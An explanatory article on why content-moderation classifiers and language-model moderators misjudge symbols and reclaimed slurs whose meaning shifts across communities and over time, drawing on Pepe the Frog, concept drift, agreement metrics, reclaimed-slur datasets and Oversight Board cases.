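# Safety classifiers and symbols whose meaning differs between communities and changes over time

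## How a sign's meaning changes, and what a safety classifier does with it

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a post, comment, image or other piece of content is to break a safety or content rule. Social media platforms run these models on what users upload, and AI developers run them on users' requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. In both settings, the model has to score signs whose meaning depends on who uses them and when. A slur can be an insult from a stranger but a greeting between friends. A rune can express a pagan faith or loyalty to neo-Nazism, and a post containing it may look the same either way.

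### Pepe the Frog, 2005 to 2019

The artist Matt Furie created Pepe the Frog in 2005 for the comic *Boy's Club* and gave him the catchphrase "feels good man". Users of forums such as 4chan and Reddit soon made the character a meme. Chatham House's *The evolution of the Pepe the Frog meme* (2023) dates the first politicised versions to 2014 and 2015. Many of these versions came from the alt-right, a loose and mostly online network of white supremacists, and Furie objected to them being made. Donald Trump retweeted a caricature of himself as Pepe in late 2015.

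On September 27, 2016, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that opposes antisemitism, added Pepe to its online database of hate symbols. ADL (2016) cited pictures of the frog with a Hitler-like moustache, a yarmulke or a Klan hood, which had spread in the preceding weeks in hateful messages to Jewish and other Twitter users. According to the database entry, *Pepe the Frog*, most uses of the character have been and still are non-bigoted, and a reader can judge a given picture only in its context.

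The ADL listed Pepe when it did because it often considers a sign only once its hateful versions have become entrenched, which in Pepe's case took the rise of the alt-right and a bitter presidential election. Segal (2016), speaking for the ADL in *Pepe the Frog*, pointed out that white supremacists had also borrowed Bart Simpson and My Little Pony, and neither became a hate symbol. A database that waits for hateful versions to become entrenched will always lag somewhat behind usage, and its entries have no set expiry date. In May 2026 the Pepe entry still described racist versions as increasing and did not mention Hong Kong.

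In Hong Kong, the frog became an emblem of the 2019 pro-democracy protests. Protesters carried it on banners and painted it on walls, often wearing a yellow hard hat and gas mask like their own. Bourke (2019) reported that the character had never had far-right connotations there or in mainland China; people knew it as the "sad frog" and had been sending it to one another from WhatsApp sticker packs. Many protesters were unaware of the American meaning, according to South China Morning Post's *How Pepe the Frog became face of Hong Kong protests*. When a New York Times article alerted them to it in August, they argued on their forums about whether the frog would harm their cause, and mostly concluded that theirs was a local meme and could stay. Furie wrote to one of them, "Pepe for the People!" The Hong Kong reading grew out of the older, harmless frog, and was current in the same year as the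 American one.

Suppose a platform had given the image one permanent label. If the label was "hateful", the platform would have deleted only harmless jokes in 2005. In the United States in late 2016, it would have deleted the Nazi frogs and a larger number of innocent ones, and in Hong Kong in 2019 it would have deleted a democracy movement's mascot. If the label was "harmless", it would have caused no trouble in 2005 and little in Hong Kong, but the platform would have left up the frogs in Klan hoods in 2016.

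Apple came close to the first policy in June 2017, when it rejected a game called *Pepe Scream* from its App Store. The rejection notice, quoted in Motherboard's *Pepe Is Banned From the Apple App Store*, called "images and references of Pepe the Frog" objectionable content, without distinguishing between uses of the character. Facebook's rule was narrower. Motherboard's *Here’s Facebook’s Internal Policy on Pepe the Frog*, published in May 2018, describes a training manual for moderators with two example pictures, one of the ordinary frog looking at its hands and one of the frog in an SS uniform outside a concentration camp. The ban covered Pepe only "in the context of hate", so moderators were to delete the picture of the frog in uniform. This rule suits Pepe's uses in 2005, 2016 and 2019 far better than a fixed label does, but applying it depends entirely on interpreting context, which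 a person can often do at a glance and a model has to learn from examples.

### From a written rule to a decision

To build a classifier, people first write a rule, for instance that users may not attack others for their religion. Annotators apply the rule to a sample of posts and label each one as violating or acceptable. Engineers then train a model on the sample, adjusting its weights until it gives scores close to 1 to posts labeled violating and close to 0 to posts labeled acceptable. The model can then score posts that no annotator has seen.

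A score has no effect until the platform sets one or more thresholds above which the system acts. For example, a platform might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest up. The right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a similar split between a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a system that deletes the post, demotes it or passes it to a review team. The reviewers' decisions then become new training data.

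A classifier picks up the meanings signs have at a particular time and in a particular community at several stages. The people who write the rule think of the signs of their own day, as Facebook's rule writers did when they singled out one cartoon frog. The sample comes from particular places and months, and images of that frog from American forums in the autumn of 2016 would include many more hateful ones than images from Hong Kong in the summer of 2019. Annotators then label the sample according to the meanings they know. Training fixes their interpretations in the model's weights without adding any new ones, and a single worldwide threshold means those interpretations are applied to everyone.

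Human review offers the best chance of recognizing a sign's local meaning when the classifier has missed it. Meta routes posts to reviewers with suitable subject and language expertise, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Language is only a rough guide to community, though, since an American white supremacist and a gay man in London both write in English. Reviewers can correct an automatic deletion only if the post's author appeals. Meta also ranks posts for review partly by how likely they are to violate its rules, so a new coded insult that the model scores low may wait a long time for the human decision that would train the model to score it higher.

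### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models

The simplest automatic moderator is a keyword list, which flags every post that contains a listed word. The counterpart for pictures is similarity matching. TSPA's *Common Automation Models* explains that the system compares a new image with ones the platform has already removed, and removes or refers any that match or nearly match. Lists and matching are fast and predictable, and they catch millions of copies of a viral image. But a list cannot distinguish a snowflake in a weather report from "snowflake" as a taunt. Meta acknowledges that matching has a similar weakness, since a screenshot of a false headline should get the same treatment as the original, but a nearly identical picture should not if two changed words make the headline true. Lists also become outdated. The ADL withdrew a separate reference work, its Glossary of Extremism,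 in the autumn of 2025. According to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *FBI cuts ties with Southern Poverty Law Center, Anti-Defamation League*, the stated reasons included that a number of entries were out of date and that people were intentionally misusing some of them.

A trained classifier scores the whole post, so the words around "snowflake" can raise or lower the score. This works when the context is clear. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), a study of words that turned into insults, observes that writers of abuse often deliberately obscure the context with double meanings they can later deny. It also cites earlier work in which models relied too heavily on the names of identity groups and wrongly flagged harmless posts that mentioned them. A trained classifier also cannot pick up a meaning that arose after its last labelled example, unless it happens to resemble something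 older.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can moderate from instructions. The platform gives it the written rule and a post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. When the rule changes, the platform only has to change the instructions. Meta began using such models for a second opinion in January 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's newer AI systems, whose type it does not specify, understand regional code words, emoji meanings and slang that change quickly. It gives results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, which don't show how well the systems handle hateful signs. A language model also reflects the period its training data comes from. Franzese and colleagues warn that these models tend to treat a word that is offensive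 today as if it had always been so. They had two Gemini 3 models list which of 522 words were hateful in the early twentieth century and which are hateful now. Two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words whose status had changed, and runs of different models agreed on about 5%. Compiling a list is harder than judging one post, but these figures are a reason not to trust a single run.

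### The two errors, and three ways for a sign to have two readings

A wrong removal, or false positive, occurs when the system treats acceptable content as a violation. Missed abuse, or a false negative, is violating content that the system leaves up. Lowering a given model's removal threshold reduces missed abuse but increases wrong removals. Reducing both requires a model that better separates acceptable posts from violating ones.

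Reclamation is the use of a slur by members of the group it targets, to express pride or closeness. A sign's in-group is the community it concerns, and everyone else is the out-group. A classifier that has seen a slur mostly in attacks will give a high score to affectionate uses by the in-group, so reclamation leads mainly to wrong removals. "Reclaim" is also used more loosely. In the fall of 2016, the ADL and Furie began a campaign, #SavePepe, to "reclaim" the frog from racists. The word "Pepe" had never targeted any group, so the campaign was an attempt to rescue a symbol, as happened with the Iron Cross. Segal recalls that the Iron Cross was once rare outside white supremacist and outlaw biker circles and is now common on clothing.

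A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, one for a few. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses "cosmopolitan" as its standard example, which many Americans take to mean "worldly" and some antisemites take to mean "Jewish". Here the in-group is the people who share the code, not those it insults. They infer the hidden meaning from the literal message and the kind of person who would phrase it that way. The out-group gets only the literal message, which the speaker can claim is all they meant if challenged. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that researchers outside the in-group may not know that a given dog whistle exists, and that its users keep changing the code to avoid notice. A safety classifier's usual error with dog whistles is therefore to miss abuse.

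Polysemy retention means that a word gains a hateful sense while keeping its harmless one. Franzese and colleagues argue that insults tend to change this way, whereas linguists who study changes of meaning have often assumed that a new sense replaces the old one throughout the population. For example, "ratchet" still refers to a tool, but in some online circles it is also a misogynistic slur. The hateful sense can be widely known, as with "snowflake", which most people recognize as an insult when they see it in a political argument. A moderation system will remove harmless posts if it bans such a word and miss abuse if it ignores the word.

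### Concept drift

Let P(label | content) stand for the probability that a piece of content, as the model receives it, deserves a given label. It is a probability because the same picture can be an attack in one post and a joke in the next, and the model may not receive what distinguishes them. The posts that reach a platform at date *t* then follow the distribution

P*ₜ*(content, label) = P*ₜ*(content) × P*ₜ*(label | content).

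Concept drift is a change over time in P*ₜ*(label | content). If 1% of the posts with a certain frog picture were hateful in 2012 and 20% were in late 2016, a score that was right in 2012 would be much too low in late 2016, even though the pixels are identical.

P*ₜ*(content) can change without any sign changing its meaning. When Hong Kong users began to post frogs in gas masks, they introduced a new kind of picture, but the older frogs kept their meaning. A model may score the new pictures inaccurately because its training data included nothing like them.

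The correct label can also change because a platform changes its rule, even if people use the sign as before. Motherboard reported that Facebook generally let users post cartoon characters even in hateful contexts, and that its manual told moderators to leave up an image of Homer Simpson with a swastika on his head. Under that general rule, the frog in the SS uniform would have stayed up too. Facebook's exception for Pepe made the frog image a violation, although it was no more hateful than before.

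Any of these can make a classifier less accurate, and a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which one is responsible. One way to find out is to have annotators relabel old posts under the old rule, as if the posts had appeared today. If the new labels differ from the originals, that suggests concept drift, provided the annotators are comparable to the original ones. If the labels stay the same but the model does badly on recent posts, the content has changed. If the labels change only under the new rule, the rule is the cause. The cause matters for retraining because recent posts labeled under an outdated rule would teach the model the wrong thing.

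Date alone does not account for Pepe in 2019, when the right label depended on where the poster stood. That calls for a second variable, the speaker's community: P(label | content, community, date). A classifier without it can at best learn an average over communities, weighted by how many of the posts come from each:

P(label | content, date) = Σ P(community | content, date) × P(label | content, community, date).

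A frog picture might be hateful in 40% of posts from an American forum and 1% of posts from Hong Kong, with 90% of the posts coming from the forum. The average is then 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 36%, which is far too high for Hong Kong and a little low for the forum. If Hong Kong's share of posts rises to half, the average drops to about 21%, even though neither community uses the picture differently. A change in who is posting can therefore look like concept drift in the pooled data. Platforms seldom know a speaker's community for certain, so they have to guess it from language, location or the surrounding conversation, and some of those guesses are wrong.

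### Macro F1 and Krippendorff's alpha

Hateful posts are usually a small minority, so plain accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier works. If 10 of 100 posts are hateful, a classifier that flags nothing is 90% accurate but useless. Macro F1 avoids this problem by averaging the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A class's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. The classifier that flags nothing has an F1 of about 0.95 on acceptable posts and 0 on hateful ones, for a macro F1 of 0.47. A classifier that flags 10 posts, 6 of them correctly, is only slightly more accurate, at 92%, but its F1 scores are 0.96 and 0.60, for a macro F1 of 0.78.

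Macro F1 is calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the annotators agree with one another. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the posts at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two annotators label 10 posts, both might call one post hateful and seven acceptable, and disagree on the other two. *D*ₒ is then 2/10 = 0.2. Of the 20 labels, 4 are "hateful" and 16 are "acceptable", so a random pair of labels would differ with probability 2 × 4 × 16 / (20 × 19), or about 0.34. Alpha is only about 0.41, although the annotators agree on 80% of the posts, because two people who rarely use the label "hateful" will often agree by chance.

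A low alpha can come from carelessness, a vague rule or a real difference in how annotators read a symbol. For example, two Americans and two Hong Kongers might label 10 frog pictures. Both Americans label the same five hateful, while both Hong Kongers label only one of those five hateful, the frog in the SS uniform. Alpha is 1 within each pair and 0.38 for all four annotators together. You can't tell from the 0.38 alone that all the disagreement is between the two groups.

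## Reclaimed LGBTQ slurs

Many LGBTQ people call themselves and their friends "queer", "dyke" or "faggot", although other people still use the same words to insult them. The right label for Pepe depended mostly on place and year, but for these words it depends heavily on whether the speaker belongs to the group the word targets, which is often unclear from the post.

### How reclamation works

The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, turns the distinction into definitions for annotators. In pride reclamation, a speaker uses the slur to express pride in belonging to the group and presents it as an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, members use the slur to express camaraderie with each other, but it remains an unacceptable name for the group. "Queer" is a good example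 of pride reclamation, since universities now teach queer studies and outsiders can use the term without offense. The use of "faggot" between friends is usually insular reclamation.

When pride reclamation succeeds, the word becomes harmless for nearly everyone. This is concept drift, and a classifier trained on recent posts can learn it. After insular reclamation, the word is still an insult when outsiders use it, however many years pass, so newer training data helps much less unless it also includes some clue about the speaker.

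The philosopher Claudia Bianchi proposed a rival explanation in 2014. On her echoic account, group members who use the slur are echoing the people who use it as an insult, while making clear that they reject the attitude behind it. The slur keeps its derogatory meaning in both uses. Irony works in much the same way. Someone caught in a downpour who says "lovely weather" may be mocking the forecast. If Bianchi is right, belonging to the group is good evidence that a speaker is echoing the slur but doesn't guarantee it, because a gay man can also use the word to wound another gay man. The account fits "queer" less well, since many people who use that word today aren't echoing anyone.

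### QueerReclaimLex

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether models take the speaker into account. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. From these they picked posts that used slurs in possibly harmless ways and that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur in each post with a blank, which gave them 109 templates. They then filled the blanks with eight slurs, including "queer", "dyke" and "fag", to create the QueerReclaimLex dataset.

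Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results, two to each post. They judged every post twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then supposing that the author did not. They labeled 15.5% of posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which defined a pejorative use of a slur as harmful only if an outsider wrote it. The annotators still labeled some posts by members harmful, most often when the member applied the slur to other people. They were also more lenient with outsiders who quoted a slur or objected to someone else's use of it. This pattern fits Bianchi's account better than it fits a simple rule that members may use the word and outsiders may not.

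Dorn and colleagues ran five models on the posts: Detoxify, Google's Perspective API and three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They report precision and recall rather than false-positive rates, but for posts by members of the group one can estimate the rates from those figures and the 15.5% share of harmful posts:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × 0.155 / 0.845.

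Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.18, which gives a false-positive rate of about 81%. The table compares this condition with a prompt that identified the author as a member of the group and included four worked examples with explanations.

| Model | Harmless posts flagged, no author information | Harmless posts flagged, membership stated and examples given | Harmful posts caught, no author information | Harmful posts caught, membership stated and examples given |
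|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 97% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 21% | 90% | 78% |
| Mistral | 38% | 11% | 65% | 28% |

The worked examples seem to have mattered more than the information that the author was a member. When the prompt stated only that a member had written the post, Llama 2 still flagged about 77% of the harmless posts, slightly more than before. Mistral's rate was low in the second condition, but it also missed most of the harmful posts. Stating that an outsider had written the post did help, raising GPT-3.5's recall on harmful posts from 0.64 to 0.80.

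In 464 posts, the wording showed that the author was a member of the group, with phrases such as "some of us". Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models did worst on these posts, where the best F1 score was 0.24. That is probably too harsh. The recall figures for this subset are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. When harmful posts are that rare, even a fairly good model has low precision, and so a low F1 score. By the same kind of calculation as before, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in the subset, compared with 81% overall, so it apparently made some use of the wording, though not nearly enough.

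The choice of slur also strongly affected the language models' scores. The word used to fill the blank, one of eight, explained at least 19% of the variation in those scores when the models had no information about the author, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments.

Detoxify had already scored every original post as toxic, so these rates apply to hard cases and don't estimate the rates on a platform. The three language models are also now obsolete. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight somewhat newer systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 300 posts. A third of the posts contained "fag" or a variant, and the rest contained one of two other slurs. Over all three slurs, the systems' agreement with community annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 by Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. WildGuard, a model built to check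 people's requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

Chance and Chang also tried adding a sentence that exempts reclaimed language to the written policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model. The model's F1 score on reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average violation score fell for derogatory posts (by 0.06) as well as for reclaimed ones (by 0.13), so the added sentence worked partly like a higher threshold. The comparison with people is a little unfair to some of the systems, because the annotators chose their labels assuming that the author belonged to the group, whereas WildGuard received only the text. And since GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, the audit doesn't show how well those would do.

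### MultiPRIDE

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far, a competition in three languages. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether an LGBTQ-related word in a post was reclaimed. The organizers collected 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022, mostly tweets. They searched first for slurs and other LGBTQ-related words, and then for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" that made reclamation more likely. They recruited 165 native speakers as annotators and tried to balance the groups by gender and by whether people identified as LGBTQ. Each post received the label that most of its five annotators chose. The teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organizers scored them on the rest.

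| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Annotators | 30 | 65 | 70 |
| Share of posts labeled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1 from the post's text alone | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| The same system's F1 on reclaimed posts | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The winning English system, which used Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms, had a macro F1 of 0.64. A system that never labeled a post as reclaimed would get about 0.48. The winning system found 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set and wrongly labeled 45 others as reclaimed. Smaller models won in Italian and Spanish, and the best Spanish team used a type of classifier that long predates language models.

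Some of the English errors may be due to the labels. With an alpha of 0.16, many majorities must have been narrow, and a different five annotators might have reversed them. In one English post labeled "reclaimed", the author says they use the word "tranny" only when working on their cars, and that trans people are too fabulous for an abbreviation. The post is friendly, but nothing in it suggests that the author is reclaiming the word. Members of the targeted groups also disagree with each other about these words, so using only LGBTQ annotators would not have removed the problem.

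The scores don't measure wrong removals either, because a post labeled "not reclaimed" can be abusive or can be a neutral remark about gay rights that no platform would want to delete.

### Why Italian looks easier

Ferrando and colleagues offer two explanations for the high Italian scores. One is that the Italian data has more reclaimed examples and better agreement. The other is that some Italian words are nearly always reclaimed or nearly always not. *Frocio* is the Italian counterpart of "faggot", and *forcio*, *forci* and *forcia* are respellings of it and its other forms with two letters swapped. In the test set, these respellings occur only in reclaimed posts, in at least 32 of the 139. All eight posts with *lella*, a word for a lesbian, are also reclaimed.

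The word "trans" is at the other extreme, since it is normally a description. It occurs in 456 Italian test posts, of which only five are reclaimed. A system that labeled every post containing "trans" as "not reclaimed" would be right about 451 posts, roughly three-quarters of all the "not reclaimed" posts in the test set, without learning anything about how people reclaim slurs.

Scores on posts with the ordinary spelling alone would be a much better test of whether a system can recognize reclamation. *Frocio* and its plural appear in 43 reclaimed posts and 105 others, and *ricchione*, another slur for gay men, appears in 14 reclaimed posts and 15 others. The organizers acknowledge that their search for words like "pride" may add another shortcut, because a system may learn to look for a rainbow instead of relying on the post's meaning. Such shortcuts may work only for a while. If homophobic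 users adopted the spelling *forcio*, a system that had learned to treat it as a sign of pride would miss their abuse.

### Author biographies

In a second part of the competition, teams working on Italian and Spanish could also use the author's profile biography. The organizers expected this to help because reclamation depends heavily on who is speaking. However, 24 results, including the organizers' baseline, can be compared with and without biographies, and 15 of them were worse with biographies. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. One team's Spanish system found only 3 of 88 reclaimed posts when it was given the biographies.

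The teams with the biggest losses blamed the biographies' content. Many biographies contained generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which gave the model no information about the slur. Most systems joined the biography to the post, and one team found that this diluted the signs of reclamation in the post itself. Another team had trained a small model on text with few emojis, but biographies contain many.

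Small changes may also be due to chance. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained the same baseline model five times from different random starting points, and its macro F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Many of the changes fall within that rough margin, but eight of the ten larger ones were losses.

Tedeschini and Fasulo used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label whether each post's author belonged to the LGBT community, based on the post and the author's biography. They then trained a second model to predict these labels and combined it with a model trained to detect reclamation. On their own held-out posts, the combined system had a macro F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the simpler baseline. Neither difference was statistically significant.

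Even a perfect guess about each author's identity would probably solve only part of the problem. In Tedeschini and Fasulo's data, DeepSeek attributed 430 of 1,086 Italian posts to members of the community, but only 207 posts in the whole set were reclaimed. If all 207 were among those 430, more than half of the posts attributed to members would still be something else, such as neutral remarks. The combined system also mistakenly classified as reclaimed a tweet that wished for the coronavirus to "clean up" among gay men and lesbians. Tedeschini and Fasulo suspect that signals about the author may have outweighed plainly hostile text.

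### The privacy cost of guessing who is LGBTQ

Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping, and add on the project's web page that they do not endorse using the model to identify or expose LGBTQ users. But their method began with a prompt that asked for a 1 if the user belonged to the LGBT community and a 0 if not. A platform that copied this step, for whatever purpose, would have a list of its users' presumed sexual orientations and gender identities. Some of those people may have told nobody, and a leak, a court order or a curious employee could expose them.

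No one knows how accurate the list would be, either. The second model agreed with DeepSeek's answers about 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish, but those answers were guesses that nobody checked with the users. A straight person wrongly listed as gay could face the same dangers as a gay person. The system would probably treat a gay man who keeps his profile neutral for safety as an outsider, and might remove posts it would have allowed from someone openly gay.

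Inferring a user's identity is riskier in some countries than in others. According to *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, LGBTQ Arabic speakers face some danger when they express themselves openly online. In countries that penalize such expression, social media is often one of their few outlets. Since inferring identity has not yet measurably improved accuracy, the risk is hard to justify even in safer countries. Platforms can instead use what the post itself reveals and let users explain themselves on appeal if they want to.

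### Moderators and slur lists at Meta

The Arabic decision concerned a November 2021 Instagram post in which an account devoted to queer Arab culture published pictures of words used to insult effeminate men, such as *zamel* and *foufou*. In the caption, written in Arabic and English, the author said that they did not condone the words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

Within three hours, two users had reported the post, one for nudity and the other for sexual solicitation. One moderator left it up, and a second removed it as hate speech. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Then another user reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it again, and a fifth rejected the author's second appeal. The post returned only because a Meta employee happened to notice the case and refer it to an internal team.

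All the moderators were fluent in Arabic, so routing the post by language had not been enough. Meta could not explain the mistakes because its moderators do not record their reasons. The Board mentions no classifier at any stage, and both removals began with a user's report. The author told the Board that homophobic trolls often mass-reported the account's posts. In 2025, Meta told the Board that it was relying more on user reports, and less on proactive detection, for hateful conduct. This change should reduce mistakes by classifiers, but it may give hostile users more influence over which posts moderators see.

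Meta bans slurs worldwide but keeps a separate list for each market, which it defines as a combination of countries and languages or dialects. It told the Board that its experts audit the lists every year and distinguish words that are offensive on their own from words that are not. After the Board took up the case, Meta audited *zamel*, removed it from the Arabic list and kept it on the list for the Maghreb. The Board did not know whether this audit was routine or a response to the case, or whether Meta enforces each market's list only in that market or everywhere. It asked Meta to publish how it creates, enforces and audits the lists, including its criteria for removing words from them.

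Better slur lists for each market would help with regional differences. In the notation P(label | content, community, date), a market's list stands in for the community, and an annual audit stands in for the date. But a Maghrebi gay man and a Maghrebi homophobe belong to the same market, so a list can't distinguish reclamation from abuse. To make that distinction, Meta relies on exceptions in its written rules, which allow slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the user's intent is clear.

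### Exceptions that moderators fail to apply

The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a case in which an automated system chose what a moderator reviewed. In January 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-image poem calling for protest against President Javier Milei's government. The second image contained *puto* and *trava*, slurs for gay men and trans women that LGBTQ activists in Argentina have reclaimed. No user reported the post, but Meta's systems detected the second image and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the other seven and decided that it broke the rules. A second reviewer agreed on appeal. The systems had not flagged the fourth image, which also contained *puto*.

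Meta told the Board that it doesn't ask moderators to infer a speaker's intent, though they may consider it when it is clear from the content itself, such as when a post says outright that its author denounces the use of a slur. Poems and jokes between friends rarely include such a statement. In this case, either the missing images or the narrow view of intent would have been enough to cause a wrong removal. A language model that received all eight images would at least have had the context that the moderator lacked.

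Meta has also gotten simpler cases wrong. *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, a 2025 Oversight Board decision, concerned a May 2024 video in which a US drag performer thanked colleagues and called themselves a "faggy martyr". Meta removed the video and restored it after the Board asked about it. The performer explained that the post helped them get bookings, so the removal threatened their income as well as their speech. Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in January 2025 but kept the word on its slur list, along with the exceptions for self-reference and empowerment.

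In September 2025, a Brazilian user posted nine images about older lesbians whose families and neighbors had passed off their relationships as close friendships. Two of the images contained *sapatão*, a slur for lesbians that the user said she and others were reclaiming. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* reports that Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur. In the Argentina case, the moderator did not have the rest of the post. Here, a word elsewhere in the post apparently counted against a harmless image, and whoever made the decision missed the friendly context around it. The Board issued its decision on April 28, 2026 (Meta, *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, 2026).

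The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), published seven weeks later on June 16, covers five more removals, two of which involved LGBTQ slurs. In a clip from Greece, a transgender drag queen used the Greek equivalent of "faggot" to describe their own walk and clothes. In the other, a Turkish speaker walking through Berlin used the Turkish equivalent and joked about shocking the city's Turks. The remaining three posts contained "cholo" as a greeting in Ecuador, "cracker" in an American rap battle, and "chamar", a caste slur that many Dalits have reclaimed, in a video about an Indian revolutionary. Meta accepts in its own *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that it removed all five posts in error.

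### Why these appeals give no error rate

Meta was wrong in all five cases in that decision, but the selection process guaranteed this. The drag, *sapatão* and June 2026 decisions are what the Board calls summary decisions, which it selects from cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake. Counting them would give an error rate of 100%, however often Meta wrongly removes reclaimed posts.

A case also gets that far only if the user appeals to the Board and the Board chooses it from among many others. The record leaves out people who gave up after the first rejection. It also leaves out abusive posts, both those Meta correctly removed and those it left up, so the cases don't show whether looser enforcement would let through more abuse than reclaimed speech. They usually don't show whether a classifier or a person made the first mistake.

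After the Brazilian case, the advocacy group GLAAD described a "repeated pattern" of suppressing LGBTQ voices (quoted in Herron-Wheeler, 2026, *Meta’s Systematic Failure in Moderating LGBTQ+ Self-Expression*). Since 2021, Meta has repeatedly made similar mistakes with reclaimed LGBTQ slurs, in Arabic, English, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek and Turkish. These cases don't establish how common such mistakes are, or whether Meta wrongly removes reclaimed slurs more often than it removes other acceptable posts.

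To estimate how many of its removals are wrong, Meta could ask members of the targeted groups in each market to relabel a random sample of removed posts that contain listed slurs. The share they found acceptable would be the share wrongly removed. A second random sample, of posts with the same words that stayed up, could be used to estimate how much abuse Meta missed. Meta has given the Board precision figures for its hate speech policy, but in 2022 the Board noted that Meta's accuracy checks did not separately measure how well it distinguished reclaimed slurs from abusive ones. In September 2024 the Board recommended that Meta publish its audits of human and automated enforcement in a form that people could compare across languages. Meta has since launched a first version of a new system for measuring accuracy, but by June 2026 it had not shared the data.

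## Slurs on which members of the targeted groups disagree

Members of a targeted group often disagree about slurs, so if Meta asked them to relabel its removals, the result would depend on which members it asked. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the 2026 study that turned pride and insular reclamation into definitions for annotators, measured this disagreement. Black annotators judged texts containing the n-word, LGBTQ annotators judged texts containing "faggot", and female annotators judged texts containing "bitch". Agreement was low within each group.

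### Asking about each text twice

The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from X and added examples from existing hate speech datasets. For each slur, they chose 100 texts from those that Detoxify had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. Twenty-one people finished the task, each labeling the texts for one slur that targets a group they belong to. They saw only the text, without the author's profile or the rest of the conversation. For each text, they noted whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, who it targeted and in what context it appeared.

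The key question was whether annotators would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech. As in QueerReclaimLex, they answered once for an in-group author and once for an out-group author. If they had answered only once, two Black annotators who both accept the n-word from Black speakers alone might have disagreed about a text simply because one pictured a Black author and the other a white one.

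| | n-word | "faggot" | "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Krippendorff's alpha: is it derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha: report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha: report it, if the author is out-group? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Answers in favor of reporting, in-group author | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Answers in favor of reporting, out-group author | 54% | 56% | 56% |
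| Gap from Perspective API, in-group author | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Gap from Perspective API, out-group author | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Agreement was no higher than 0.33 on any question. Averaged over the three slurs, alpha was about 0.10 for the kind of reclamation and 0.11 for the slur's main context. Specifying the group a text's author belonged to changed the annotators' answers a lot, but they still disagreed about which texts to report.

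Agreement about outsiders' use of the n-word was slightly worse than chance. This could happen if annotators applied fixed rules about the word instead of judging each text individually. If three of the six wanted to report every outsider who used it and the other three wanted to report none, alpha would be about −0.2. The published totals aren't enough to confirm this explanation, but both n-word annotators the researchers interviewed thought that only in-group members should use the word.

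### Missing context and different standards

Some of the disagreement was about what a text meant. One annotator took a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Some texts used "fag" to mean a cigarette, and at least one used "bitch" to mean a dog.

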